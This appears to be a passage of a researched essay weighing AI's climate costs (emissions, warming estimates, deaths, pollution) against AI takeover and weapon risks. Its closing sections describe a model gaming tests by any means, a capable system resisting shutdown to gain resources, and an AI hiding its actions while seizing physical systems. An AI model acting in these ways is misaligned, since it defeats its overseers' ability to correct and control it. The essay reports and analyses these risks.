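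Timing also makes it harder for AI's savings to offset its emissions. *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) describes a "carbon debt" that builds up because AI's emissions are growing now, while most savings will come later. If AI adds 300 million tonnes of emissions a year for ten years, it must then save 300 million tonnes a year more than it emits for another ten years to repay the debt. Because warming follows the running total of CO2 emitted, full repayment would bring the temperature back close to where it would have been, but it would not restore crops, homes or ice lost in the meantime.

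### The case for faster clean technology

Many people who expect AI to help the climate are thinking of inventions rather than efficiency gains such as better thermostats. Neither the Alpines' model nor the IEA's estimate of savings includes breakthroughs in areas such as fusion and long-duration energy storage. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised the Alpines, told Axios that he doesn't know how anyone could anticipate and model them. The omission matters because, as Stern and colleagues note, the IEA has estimated that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations.

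AI has already sped up some of the early work. According to the IEA, AI at a US laboratory predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than standard calculations and reduced years of screening to a few days. One candidate could cut the lithium in a battery by about 70%. However, researchers still have to show that a promising material lasts, and manufacturers have to make it cheaply in large amounts. So far, AI has done much less to shorten those stages.

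Brian Janous, who used to work with Holly Alpine at Microsoft and now runs a data-centre developer, told Axios that clean technology is "going to win anyway", so people should concentrate on using AI to help it. That is a good reason to be hopeful about the climate, but it weakens the claim that AI will offset its own emissions. If clean technology would win without AI, that win belongs in the baseline, and only the reductions from reaching it sooner can be credited to AI. Stern and colleagues similarly assume that AI will have little effect on the adoption of solar and wind, because both are already so cheap and attractive.

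Even a slightly faster decline in power-sector emissions could make a large difference, though. Power generation emitted 15.3 GtCO2e in 2023. If those emissions fell in a straight line to zero over 29 years instead of 30, the world would avoid about 7.7 GtCO2e, as much as data centres would emit in 22 years at the IEA's 2035 rate. If AI instead stretched the decline to 31 years, by making gas cheaper or raising electricity demand, it would add the same amount.

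## How much warming could AI add?

The simplest way to estimate AI's warming is to add up its emissions over the century and multiply by the warming per tonne. For data centres alone, this gives about 0.01°C by 2100. Models that include AI's effect on economic growth give higher figures, up to 0.8°C, but the highest figure assumes that AI transforms the economy while governments do little about emissions.

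### Data centres alone

Suppose data-centre emissions rise in a straight line from about 175 million tonnes a year in 2025 to 350 million in 2035, as the IEA projects, and then stay at that level until 2100.

- From 2025 to 2035 the average is about 262 million tonnes a year, so ten years add 2.6 billion tonnes.
- From 2035 to 2100, 65 years at 350 million tonnes add 22.8 billion.
- The total is about 25 billion tonnes, or seven months of the world's present CO2 emissions.
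- At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that adds 0.011°C.

AI could add 0.007°C to 0.016°C of warming, based on the likely range for warming per tonne emitted. Warming depends on the running total of emissions, so their timing makes little difference.

This calculation includes data centres that do no AI work but leaves out emissions from making hardware, and the two errors roughly cancel out. If AI's electricity and hardware together emitted 330 million tonnes a year from 2030 to 2100, the total would be about 23 billion tonnes.

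Assuming flat emissions after 2035 still allows the industry to grow, because power grids are getting cleaner. The IEA expects the world's emissions per kilowatt-hour to fall by 3.6% a year between 2025 and 2027. If that rate continued, data centres' electricity use would have to grow about elevenfold between 2035 and 2100 to keep their emissions at 350 million tonnes.

To cause ten times as much warming, about 0.11°C, data centres would have to emit an average of 3.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for 75 years. That is 9% of the world's present fossil CO2 emissions. At today's rough average of 360 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, they would have to use 9,400 TWh a year, nearly a third of the electricity the world now generates. At 100 grams, they would have to use more than the world now generates. So demand would have to grow enormously, and clean power would have to fail to keep up with it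 for most of the century.

En-ROADS, a climate simulator built by the non-profit Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan School of Management, does give a figure of about that size. It projects that the direct effect of AI and data centres will be "on the order of a tenth of a degree" by 2100, according to Walsh, in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*. By the warming-per-tonne rule, 0.1°C takes about 220 billion tonnes. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* explains that the simulator calculates data-centre emissions by multiplying five factors, including population, income per person and the amount of computing per unit of economic output, all of which grow. The gap between 0.01°C and 0.1°C therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about the decades after 2035, which nobody can forecast well.

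### Putting AI into a model of the economy

Neither figure includes the emissions that AI causes by making the economy grow. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, the economists Huiying Ye, Richard Tol and Fangzhi Wang estimate these too, and weigh the resulting damage against AI's economic benefits. They use a modified version of DICE, an integrated assessment model that links economic growth, emissions, warming and the damage that warming does to the economy. The economist William Nordhaus first developed DICE around 1990, and Ye, Tol and Wang started from the version in Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*.

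DICE treats the world as a single economy and moves forward five years at a time:

1. Workers and machines produce the world's output, and productivity grows over time.
2. Production emits greenhouse gases, though emissions per unit of output gradually fall.
3. CO2 builds up in the air and warms the planet.
4. Warming destroys a share of output equal to 0.003467 × (warming in °C)². This comes to 3.1% at 3°C and 7% at 4.5°C.
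5. People consume some of what is left, invest some of it and spend the rest on cutting emissions.

An imaginary planner chooses how to divide the output in the last step to maximize people's total well-being over time, giving less weight to the future. Researchers can also fix the climate policy and see what follows. In the weak-policy baseline, the world average carbon price is $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching only about $43 in 2100.

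Ye, Tol and Wang add an AI sector with its own workers and capital. AI speeds up productivity growth, though by less and less as new ideas become harder to find. It also automates work, which raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital. By improving forecasts and warnings, it can eventually prevent up to 42% of climate damage, with half of that effect in place by 2050. Its effect on emissions, before any climate policy, is

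emissions = (1 − share saved by using AI) × (ordinary capital × its emissions per dollar + AI capital × its emissions per dollar).

The share saved can reach 10%. The researchers set it so that AI saves 3 billion tonnes in 2035, which is between the estimates of possible savings from the IEA and from Stern and colleagues.

They then run two cases. In the first, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information and communications technology did. Income per person is 14% higher in 2100 than it would be without AI, before counting climate damage. In the second, AI starts a new industrial revolution, and by 2100 income per person is growing by 4.1% a year instead of 1.8%. They base this faster growth on three past industrial revolutions, each of which more than doubled the growth rate.

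### A tenth of a degree or eight tenths

Under weak climate policy, the world warms by 3.4°C by 2100 without AI. ICT-like AI raises this by 0.1°C, and an AI industrial revolution raises it by 0.8°C, to 4.2°C. The table shows where the emissions in 2100 come from. The savings are the difference between the published total and the sum of the other rows.

| Billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100 | ICT-like AI | AI industrial revolution |
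|---|---|---|
| Emissions without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by changes in the wider economy | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by using AI | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |

By the warming-per-tonne rule, 0.8°C of warming would take nearly 1,800 billion tonnes of extra CO2, about 70 times as much as in the data-centre calculation. Some of this comes from people producing and consuming more, but in the industrial-revolution case most of it comes from computing. AI is so profitable that investors fund it instead of other machines, which at first lowers emissions in the rest of the economy. By 2100 computing emits more CO2 than the world now emits from all fossil fuels.

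If weak climate policy continues indefinitely, most of the warming that ICT-like AI adds in the model comes after 2100. Warming eventually peaks at 5.4°C without AI and 6.4°C with it, a difference of a full degree, compared with a tenth of a degree in 2100. But this assumes that governments keep climate policy weak for generations in a world that is already 3.5°C warmer, so we can learn little from it about what will probably happen.

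The En-ROADS model gives an intermediate result. Walsh reports that with no new climate policies, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C if AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger. The extra 0.3°C is about three times the direct effect of data centres in the same model. En-ROADS leaves out enabled emissions and AI climate solutions, according to Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs*, so the net effect could be higher or lower.

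### Do the benefits outweigh the climate costs?

Ye, Tol and Wang express gains and losses as permanent changes in consumption, so a 2% loss is as bad as consuming 2% less every year forever. AI with an effect like that of ICT brings a gain of 7.6%, of which climate costs cancel 1.6 percentage points under weak policy. AI with an effect like that of the industrial revolution brings a gain of 87%, of which climate costs cancel 23 points. Climate change therefore cancels about a fifth of AI's benefits in the first case and about a quarter in the second, but people are still better off with AI.

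Climate policy reduces these losses a lot. The next table compares weak policy, the carbon tax that maximises well-being in the model, and a strict 2°C limit. The temperatures are the highest reached this century.

| Climate policy | Warming without AI | With ICT-like AI | With AI industrial revolution | Share of AI's gains lost (ICT, revolution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C | 21%, 27% |
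| Best carbon tax | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C | 4%, 1% |
| 2°C limit | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | 11%, 3% |

With the best carbon tax, the world is slightly cooler after an AI industrial revolution than it is without AI under weak policy. But even with that tax, AI still adds 0.2°C of warming in one case and 0.7°C in the other. ICT-like AI protects people from some climate damage, so each tonne of emissions does less harm and the best tax is lower. In the industrial-revolution case, the best tax starts lower than it would without AI but is higher by 2100. Emissions reach net zero by then, but the much bigger economy has emitted more along the way. Only the 2°C limit removes AI's extra warming, and it costs more than the tax because cutting emissions faster is more expensive.

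Climate policy also doesn't reduce AI investment in the model. In the industrial-revolution case, the planner invests 5.1% of output in AI in 2100 under weak policy and 12.7% under the 2°C limit. Warming damages the economy that would use AI, so limiting warming makes AI a better investment. A government that accepted this result would have no reason to weaken climate policy for the sake of AI.

### How far to trust the numbers

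The weak-policy baseline is probably too pessimistic. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and the model's 3.4°C is at the top of the tracker's range. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports a UN Environment Programme estimate of 2.8°C. Without AI, the model's emissions rise to 61.8 billion tonnes in 2100, over 40% more than current global CO2 emissions. Climate Action Tracker, however, thinks emissions could be close to a peak. If each dollar of output causes less CO2 than the model assumes, growth from AI will also cause less warming.

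The computing figures are weaker still. The model's starting figure for AI, 220 million tonnes in 2020, is too high, but that may not matter much by itself, since AI's emissions, including hardware, could pass that level around 2030. The emissions per dollar of AI capital matter more, because the model applies this ratio, with gradual reductions, to a huge future stock of capital. Ye, Tol and Wang calculate the ratio by dividing emissions from data centres by an estimate of AI capital based mainly on investment in private AI companies. The two numbers describe different things, so their ratio could easily be far off.

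If the true ratio were a fifth of the assumed one and nothing else changed, computing in the industrial-revolution case would emit 8 billion tonnes in 2100 instead of 40 billion. AI's net addition to emissions would fall from 49 billion tonnes to about 20 billion.

The researchers assume that emissions per dollar fall faster for AI than for the rest of the economy until 2050, and at the same rate afterwards. That seems too slow for an industry that runs on electricity, which is easier to clean up than most other energy. In their sensitivity tests, the rate at which AI's emissions per dollar fall before 2050 affects warming more than AI's ability to save emissions does in the industrial-revolution case, but less in the ICT case.

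Even so, the conclusion that AI raises emissions under weak policy is firmer than the estimate of how much. To cancel the increase, AI would have to cut the whole economy's emissions per unit of output by about 28% in the ICT case and 90% in the industrial-revolution case, far more than the 10% the researchers allow. Cheaper clean technology might not be enough either. Walsh describes an En-ROADS test in which AI halves the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grows much faster, but the climate benefit is negligible because many of the new plants replace renewables that companies would otherwise have built.

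The share of AI's benefits lost to climate change is also uncertain because of how it is measured. The researchers compare each case with an ideal world in which AI brings its benefits without extra warming. AI's gains are the same under all three climate policies, which suggests that this ideal world always follows the cooler path of the best carbon tax. If so, the losses under weak policy include damage from the policy itself, much of which would occur without AI. In the ICT case, warming of 3.5°C instead of 3.4°C raises damage in 2100 by only about 0.24% of output, before counting AI's help with adaptation. The gap widens after 2100, but AI's own climate costs are probably less than a fifth of its gains in this case.

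However, the damage formula may understate the harm from warming. Barrage and Nordhaus note that the studies behind it generally omit extreme events, the loss of species and social unrest. They add 1% of output for tipping points at 3°C and 0.5% for other missing harms, though the 0.5% is a judgement. They also warn that the formula is not well suited to warming above 4°C, a level the industrial-revolution case passes this century. The physical side of DICE could also be too mild, because it treats the strength of climate feedbacks as fixed. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed climate feedback assumptions systematically underestimate policy-relevant economic risks*, find that this simplification understates the economic risks.

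In the standard formula, warming reduces each year's output but doesn't directly slow productivity growth. Ye, Tol and Wang also test a version in which 3°C of warming lowers growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year, which alone would leave the economy about 26% smaller after 50 years. In this version, under weak policy, climate costs equal 106% of the gains from ICT-like AI, leaving people slightly worse off, and 45% of the gains from AI like the industrial revolution. With the best carbon tax, the figure for ICT-like AI falls to 8%. So the finding that AI does more good than harm under weak policy depends on warming not slowing growth this much, and economists disagree about whether it does.

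It also depends on DICE treating everyone as one average household, so that a gain for shareholders in California can offset a loss to farmers in Bangladesh. And because damage is always a percentage of output, the model can't represent a collapse from which the economy never recovers. DICE can help compare AI's benefits with ordinary climate damage, but it can't show how likely AI's extra warming is to end civilisation.

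### Which figure to use

The data-centre calculation continues present projections for one industry. In the industrial-revolution case, income per person is doubling every 17 years by 2100, computing emits more than 100 times what the IEA expects from data centres in 2035, and governments still charge very little for carbon.

Such a rich world seems unlikely to leave climate policy so weak. In DICE, without AI, reaching net zero in 2100 costs 2.7% of output, while 4.2°C of warming costs about 6% before any adaptation. Cutting emissions in 2100 would not undo earlier warming, but people that rich could easily afford to start much sooner. But strong climate policy is already worth its cost in the model and governments have not adopted it, so greater wealth would not guarantee that they cut emissions.

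Anyone who uses the 0.8°C figure to argue that climate change is the more likely danger from AI also has to accept that AI may become extremely powerful, which makes the risk of losing control of it harder to dismiss. Hattiangadi and colleagues, however, call the expectation of artificial general intelligence pure speculation. AI might start an industrial revolution without becoming that capable, but someone who doubts that AI will transform the world should mostly use the lower estimates, which range from about 0.01°C for data centres to 0.1°C with modest economic growth.

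## What would that warming do, and could it end civilisation?

Data centres alone would warm the planet by an estimated hundredth of a degree. Even that small amount would affect billions of people for many decades, and economists have estimated how many of them warming on that scale would kill.

### Deaths per tonne

The mortality cost of carbon is the number of extra deaths that one more tonne of CO2 causes on average. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, introduced this measure by adding deaths from heat and cold to an older version of the DICE model. The calculation for each year is

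extra deaths = rise in the death rate per degree × degrees added by the tonne × deaths that year without climate change,

and the total is the sum over every year from 2020 to 2100. To estimate the first term, Bressler surveyed 100 studies and chose the three that came closest to covering the whole world and allowing for how people adapt to heat.

Bressler's central estimate is that if the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, one person dies for every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020, about what 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. If it warms by 2.4°C, one person dies for every 9,318 tonnes. Each extra tonne does more harm in a hotter world because deaths rise faster than temperature. Bressler estimates that climate change kills roughly 100,000 people a year while warming is below 2°C, but more than four million a year at 4°C.

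Current policies put the world on course for about 2.8°C of warming. Linear interpolation between Bressler's two results gives one death per 7,400 tonnes at that level. *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) uses a newer model and gives almost the same ratio, one death per 7,309 tonnes emitted in 2025. That figure includes deaths up to 2300, only half of which occur within a century. It also assumes that people become less vulnerable to heat as they get richer. If they don't, the estimate rises to one death per 2,542 tonnes.

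The table applies these ratios to one year of data-centre emissions at the IEA's 2035 level (350 million tonnes) and to the 25 billion tonnes that data centres might emit by 2100.

| Tonnes per death | Assumptions | Deaths from 350 million tonnes | Deaths from 25 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,434 | 4.1°C of warming, deaths to 2100 | 79,000 | 5.6 million |
| 9,318 | 2.4°C of warming, deaths to 2100 | 38,000 | 2.7 million |
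| 7,309 | Deaths to 2300, vulnerability to heat falls | 48,000 | 3.4 million |
| 2,542 | Deaths to 2300, vulnerability stays the same | 138,000 | 9.8 million |

The third row is probably the best guide, because the first assumes a much hotter world than now seems likely. The last column is the roughest, because Bressler calculated the ratios for tonnes emitted in 2020 or 2025, and a tonne emitted in 2090 has only ten years to harm anyone before 2100.

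The science of heat deaths is uncertain too. Bressler's low estimate for 2020 emissions is below zero, meaning that warming would save lives on balance. This could happen if milder winters prevented more deaths than hotter summers caused. The high estimate is three times the central one. All of these ratios cover only deaths from temperature and leave out hunger, infectious disease, floods and war, which is why Bressler thinks the 2021 estimate is probably too low.

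Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, tried to include deaths from hunger, disease and violence, and arrived at one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of CO2. The estimate is based on a guess that a trillion tonnes of carbon would cause a billion premature deaths, so it's useful as a check on the order of magnitude but not as independent evidence for any particular figure.

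Most of the people who die will not be the ones using AI. In Bressler's newer model, 83% of the deaths are in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and 75% are in southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Only 2% are in the Western Hemisphere, although the US alone uses nearly half the world's data-centre electricity.

The same ratio applies to emissions that AI prevents. Achieving all 1,400 million tonnes of savings that the IEA considers possible in 2035 would prevent about 190,000 deaths. By the Alpines' low estimate, AI's effect on fossil fuel use would add 470 million tonnes of emissions a year, which would cause about 64,000 deaths.

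### Air pollution and water

Coal and gas power plants also release fine particles, and gases that form more of them in the air. The particles can cause asthma, heart disease and early death within years rather than decades. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimated the damage from US data centres. They assigned data centres a share of the pollution from each region's power plants, as Guidi and colleagues did for CO2. They then used an EPA model to estimate where the wind carries the pollution, how many people it harms and what this costs.

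They estimate that data centres caused about 433 deaths (range 320 to 546) and $6.7 billion in health costs in 2023. Those costs are 1.3% of the health costs from all the fuel that Americans burn in power plants, factories and buildings. By 2028 they expect 705 to 1,262 deaths a year and costs of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion, depending on how fast data centres grow. These figures cover all data centres, not only AI. The model relies on pollution projections under the rules in force in 2018, so the 2028 estimates could be far off.

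The harm is uneven, with households in the worst-affected county bearing about seven times the average cost. Several of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, partly because coal plants there supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. Diesel backup generators caused 32 of the 433 deaths, but Han and colleagues assumed that the generators emit only 10% of what their permits allow. In a long blackout they could emit far more.

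The deaths from air pollution are easier to trace to data centres than deaths from warming, but there are probably far fewer. The 176 TWh that US data centres used in 2023 would have produced about 65 million tonnes of CO2 at the average carbon intensity of the US grid. By Bressler's newer ratio, those emissions would cause roughly 8,900 deaths, about 20 times as many as the air pollution. The deaths from warming are spread over nearly three centuries, though, and almost all of them are outside the US.

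On-site gas plants can cause heavy local pollution. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, studied the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2, an AI data centre owned by SpaceXAI. They compared satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide on the same days and hours in 2024, 2025 and 2026. From April to July 2026, the amount above the site rose by about half relative to its surroundings. In data from a second satellite, this was the most unusual change among 656 urban locations in the US. The pollution also increased as the company added turbines and spread downwind, which makes another source unlikely.

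About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds of them live across the state line in Tennessee, 76% are Black and 27% are below the poverty line. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 deaths a year through fine particles, or about 8.5 using a newer study of how particles affect health. Over 80% of these deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that allowed the turbines. The estimate leaves out ozone and childhood asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide.

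Much of this harm is avoidable. Turbines without catalytic filters for nitrogen oxides produced 78% of the electricity but 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Mississippi did not require the filters because it treated the turbines as temporary equipment that would stay for less than a year. Over that period the filters cost more than the harm they prevent, but over 30 years their benefits are about one and a half times their cost. Since a company can move a turbine between sites for decades, Qiang and colleagues reasonably suggest that emission limits should apply to the turbine wherever it is used.

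Data centres also use water, both to cool servers and indirectly through power stations' cooling. The harm depends mostly on where and when they take it. National and global totals are a poor guide to the damage, because water taken from a shrinking aquifer in a drought leaves less for farms and households, while the same amount from a large river in a wet winter may affect nobody. Water use does not build up into a worldwide problem as CO2 does, and there is no serious argument that it could end civilisation.

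### The worst the climate could do

None of the death tolls cited so far comes close to threatening human survival. Bressler's 4.1°C scenario leads to 83 million deaths by 2100, about 1% of the people alive today. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a global catastrophe as the loss of 25% of the world's population together with severe disruption to systems such as food supply, and treats extinction as a separate, worse outcome. To cause either, climate change would have to do harm that ordinary estimates of heat deaths leave out.

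Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to what that might be. They give four reasons for concern:

- Climate change played a part in the fall of some past societies and in all five of the mass extinctions in the fossil record.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- Many smaller stresses, such as crop failures and financial losses, could combine and make several systems fail at once.
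- It could leave people less able to recover from an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war.

Tipping points are one way warming could do more damage than a smooth curve predicts, and the world has probably already reached one. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *World reaches first climate tipping point* (2025) reports that warm-water coral reefs are now dying on a large scale. IFLScience's *Earth breaches its first climate tipping point* puts the reefs' threshold at around 1.2°C of warming. This is a disaster for the reefs and the people who depend on them, but it shows that crossing a tipping point need not endanger civilisation.

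Other tipping points could be much worse. Halstead (2022), in *Climate change and longtermism*, is most concerned about three. The Atlantic currents that carry warm water north could collapse, which would probably weaken the monsoons that farmers in India and West Africa rely on. The West Antarctic ice sheet could collapse and raise the sea by about 5 metres over a century. At very high CO2 levels, a type of low cloud that reflects sunlight could break up, adding about 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues also worry about cascades, in which crossing one threshold makes it easier to cross another.

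Less warming than that could cause crop failures. Four regions produce most of the world's maize exports, and Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the chance that all four lose more than 10% of their harvest in the same year.

 That chance rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

### Why extinction is unlikely

Extreme warming now looks less likely than it did a decade ago. Halstead puts the chance of 4°C of warming on current policies at around 5% and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%. The clouds would break up only at about 1,200 parts per million of CO2, nearly three times the level when Halstead wrote.

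Even very high temperatures would probably not kill everyone. The most plausible direct route to extinction is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds itself until the planet is uninhabitable. Halstead finds that this would take at least 3,000 parts per million of CO2, more than people could reach by burning all recoverable fossil fuels. The Earth has also been more than 17°C hotter in the past without losing all life, though this is weaker evidence because life can survive in conditions that human farming can't. After building several models, Halstead struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000.

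The philosopher Toby Ord gave a higher figure in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within a century (reported in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020). Ord has since said in *The Precipice Revisited* that the risk is lower, but he didn't give a new number. One reason is that emissions are well below the worst scenarios. The other is better evidence on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. The IPCC used to put this at 1.5°C to 4.5°C and now puts it at 2.5°C to 4°C, with a 95% chance that it is below 5°C.

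Kemp and colleagues interpret the same evidence more pessimistically and give an 18% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's range, which leaves only about a one in six chance that sensitivity is above 4°C, if the probability outside the range is split evenly between higher and lower values. But they are right that a small chance of extreme warming can matter more than the most likely outcome.

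Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, object that scientists already study extreme scenarios extensively. Kemp and colleagues' projection that 2 billion people will live in extremely hot places by 2070 assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy, which Burgess and colleagues consider implausible. For a more realistic high scenario, with 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming, they cite damage of about 2% to 15% of world output in 2100, with income per person still more than doubling in most countries. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp and colleagues answer that how often scientists use hot scenarios is a poor measure of how well they have studied catastrophe. This is a good reply, since a study can assume 4°C of warming and still cover only crop yields. It supports doing more research, but it isn't evidence that the risk is high.

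The low estimates are also less independent than they seem. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports in *Extinction of the human species* that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both judge the direct risk to be very low, but MacAskill drew on Halstead's research.

### Famine, war and weak states

If climate change leads to extinction, it will probably do so by making some other disaster more likely. A typical chain starts with failed harvests, which raise food prices and weaken governments. Civil wars follow, then a war between countries, and finally the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Kemp and colleagues found that many of today's most fragile states are in places that could become extremely hot.

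The early links have the most support. Warming damages harvests, and Halstead says researchers agree that the risk of climate-related conflict is greatest in poorer countries. They also agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil war than poverty and weak government, but they disagree about the future. There is some evidence that countries in civil wars get into more military disputes with other countries. Very little research supports the next link, from those disputes to war between great powers. Halstead can see climate change contributing to a war between India and Pakistan or India and China, but not easily to one between the US and either Russia or China.

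Even a nuclear war might not cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, mostly through famine, though other researchers expect less smoke and less severe cooling. That many deaths would easily meet Kemp and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe, but billions of people would survive.

Halstead's best guess for the total indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he again found it hard to get above 1 in 1,000. He admits that many of the inputs have almost no literature behind them. An explicit estimate is better than a vague sense of danger because others can see which assumption they reject, but the true risk could easily be ten times higher or lower. Even at 4°C of warming, average food consumption per person is likely to be higher than today because farming keeps improving. Climate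 change could therefore cause terrible regional famines without bringing down civilisation everywhere.

### AI's share of the risk

Nobody knows exactly where the tipping points are, so even the small amount of warming that AI adds could push the climate past one. Suppose a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 2°C and 4°C, and warming ends up somewhere in that range. Then the extra 0.011°C from data centres has about a 1 in 180 chance of crossing it. For a threshold like the collapse of an ice sheet, that adds seriously to the expected harm. The chance that the extra warming leads to extinction is far smaller.

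To estimate that chance, one can start with Ord's 1 in 1,000 and ask how much AI's warming increases it:

added risk = existing risk × ((1 + AI's warming ÷ warming without AI)ⁿ − 1)

If n is 1, the risk rises in proportion to warming. That increase is probably too slow, since the danger is concentrated at high temperatures. If n is 5, doubling the warming makes the risk 32 times as high. Both values are only illustrations.

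| AI's effect | Added warming | Added risk if n = 1 | Added risk if n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone | 0.011°C on top of 2.8°C | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Modest economic growth | 0.1°C on top of 3.4°C | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 6,400 |
| An AI industrial revolution | 0.8°C on top of 3.4°C | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 530 |

Using Halstead's best guess of 1 in 100,000 would make every figure in the last two columns a hundred times smaller. But the figures in the last two rows could be too low, because they are for a hotter world than Ord probably had in mind.

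Warming from data centres alone would be more likely to cause extinction than an AI takeover or weapon only if the chance of extinction from those two were below roughly 1 in 50,000. The 1 in 530 figure is much higher, but it applies only if AI transforms the economy while governments do little about emissions.

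## How likely are the sudden extinction scenarios?

Most published estimates of the risk from AI takeovers and AI-made weapons are hundreds or thousands of times higher than the rough figure of 1 in 50,000 for warming from data centres. But nobody can test such estimates against past cases, so the reasons behind them matter more than the figures.

### The takeover argument

The argument that AI systems could escape human control and take over has four steps:

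1. Companies build AI systems that are more capable than people at most intellectual work, including planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that differ from ours.
3. They have the means to act on those goals.
4. People fail to stop them.

These steps lead to a takeover. Extinction needs a fifth, in which the systems kill everyone or take something that people can't live without.

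*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes how the first step could happen through an intelligence explosion, which would leave people little time to notice a problem. But slower progress could also produce systems more capable than their makers, so the argument doesn't depend on an explosion.

The second step could happen even though companies want their products to do what customers ask, because developers don't write a model's goals line by line. They train it by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, which is only a proxy for what they want. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to make the tests pass by any means available. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists this problem, "proxy gaming", first among the dangers of rogue AI. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024)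 quotes Anthropic's statement that no one knows how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless.

A slightly wrong goal need not be dangerous. The worry is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so a capable system might resist shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI catastrophe doesn't require consciousness, hostility or an explicit intention to harm people. This reasoning shows how a system could come to seek power. It doesn't show how often training would produce such a system, and many training mistakes just make a product unreliable.

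The third step is getting easier as companies give AI agents access to code, money and email. The fourth depends partly on competition. A country that fears losing an AI arms race may accept some risk of extinction, and a company that stops to investigate a warning sign may fall behind its competitors.

The weapon scenario requires fewer conditions, because a person rather than the AI supplies the goal. But that person must want to kill everyone or be willing to release something that might.

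*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the strongest form of the takeover argument. The institute's researchers think extinction is unacceptably likely if AI development continues on its default path. They find the risk acceptable in only one of the futures they consider, where countries build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and use it.

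### Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

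They looked at three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for it to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.
- **Pathogens.** The team could not rule this route out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An attacker would therefore also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
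- **Climate.** Speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people would move to places where they could still live, even if that meant the poles. Heating the whole planet beyond survival would take huge amounts of gases far more potent than CO2.

The climate finding bears on reading (c), the claim that a ruined climate is the more probable route from AI to extinction. Among the climate routes, RAND considered only a deliberate, secret attack to be a true extinction threat. Data centres' emissions play no part in such an attack, so anyone worried about it is worried about an AI takeover or an AI-made weapon. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND also found it unclear how AI would help with such an attack.

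By any of these routes, the team concluded, an AI would fail unless it had all of four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The last survivors may be the hardest to kill. People run the power stations and data centres that AI needs, so an AI would have to keep working without them while it searched for anyone still alive.

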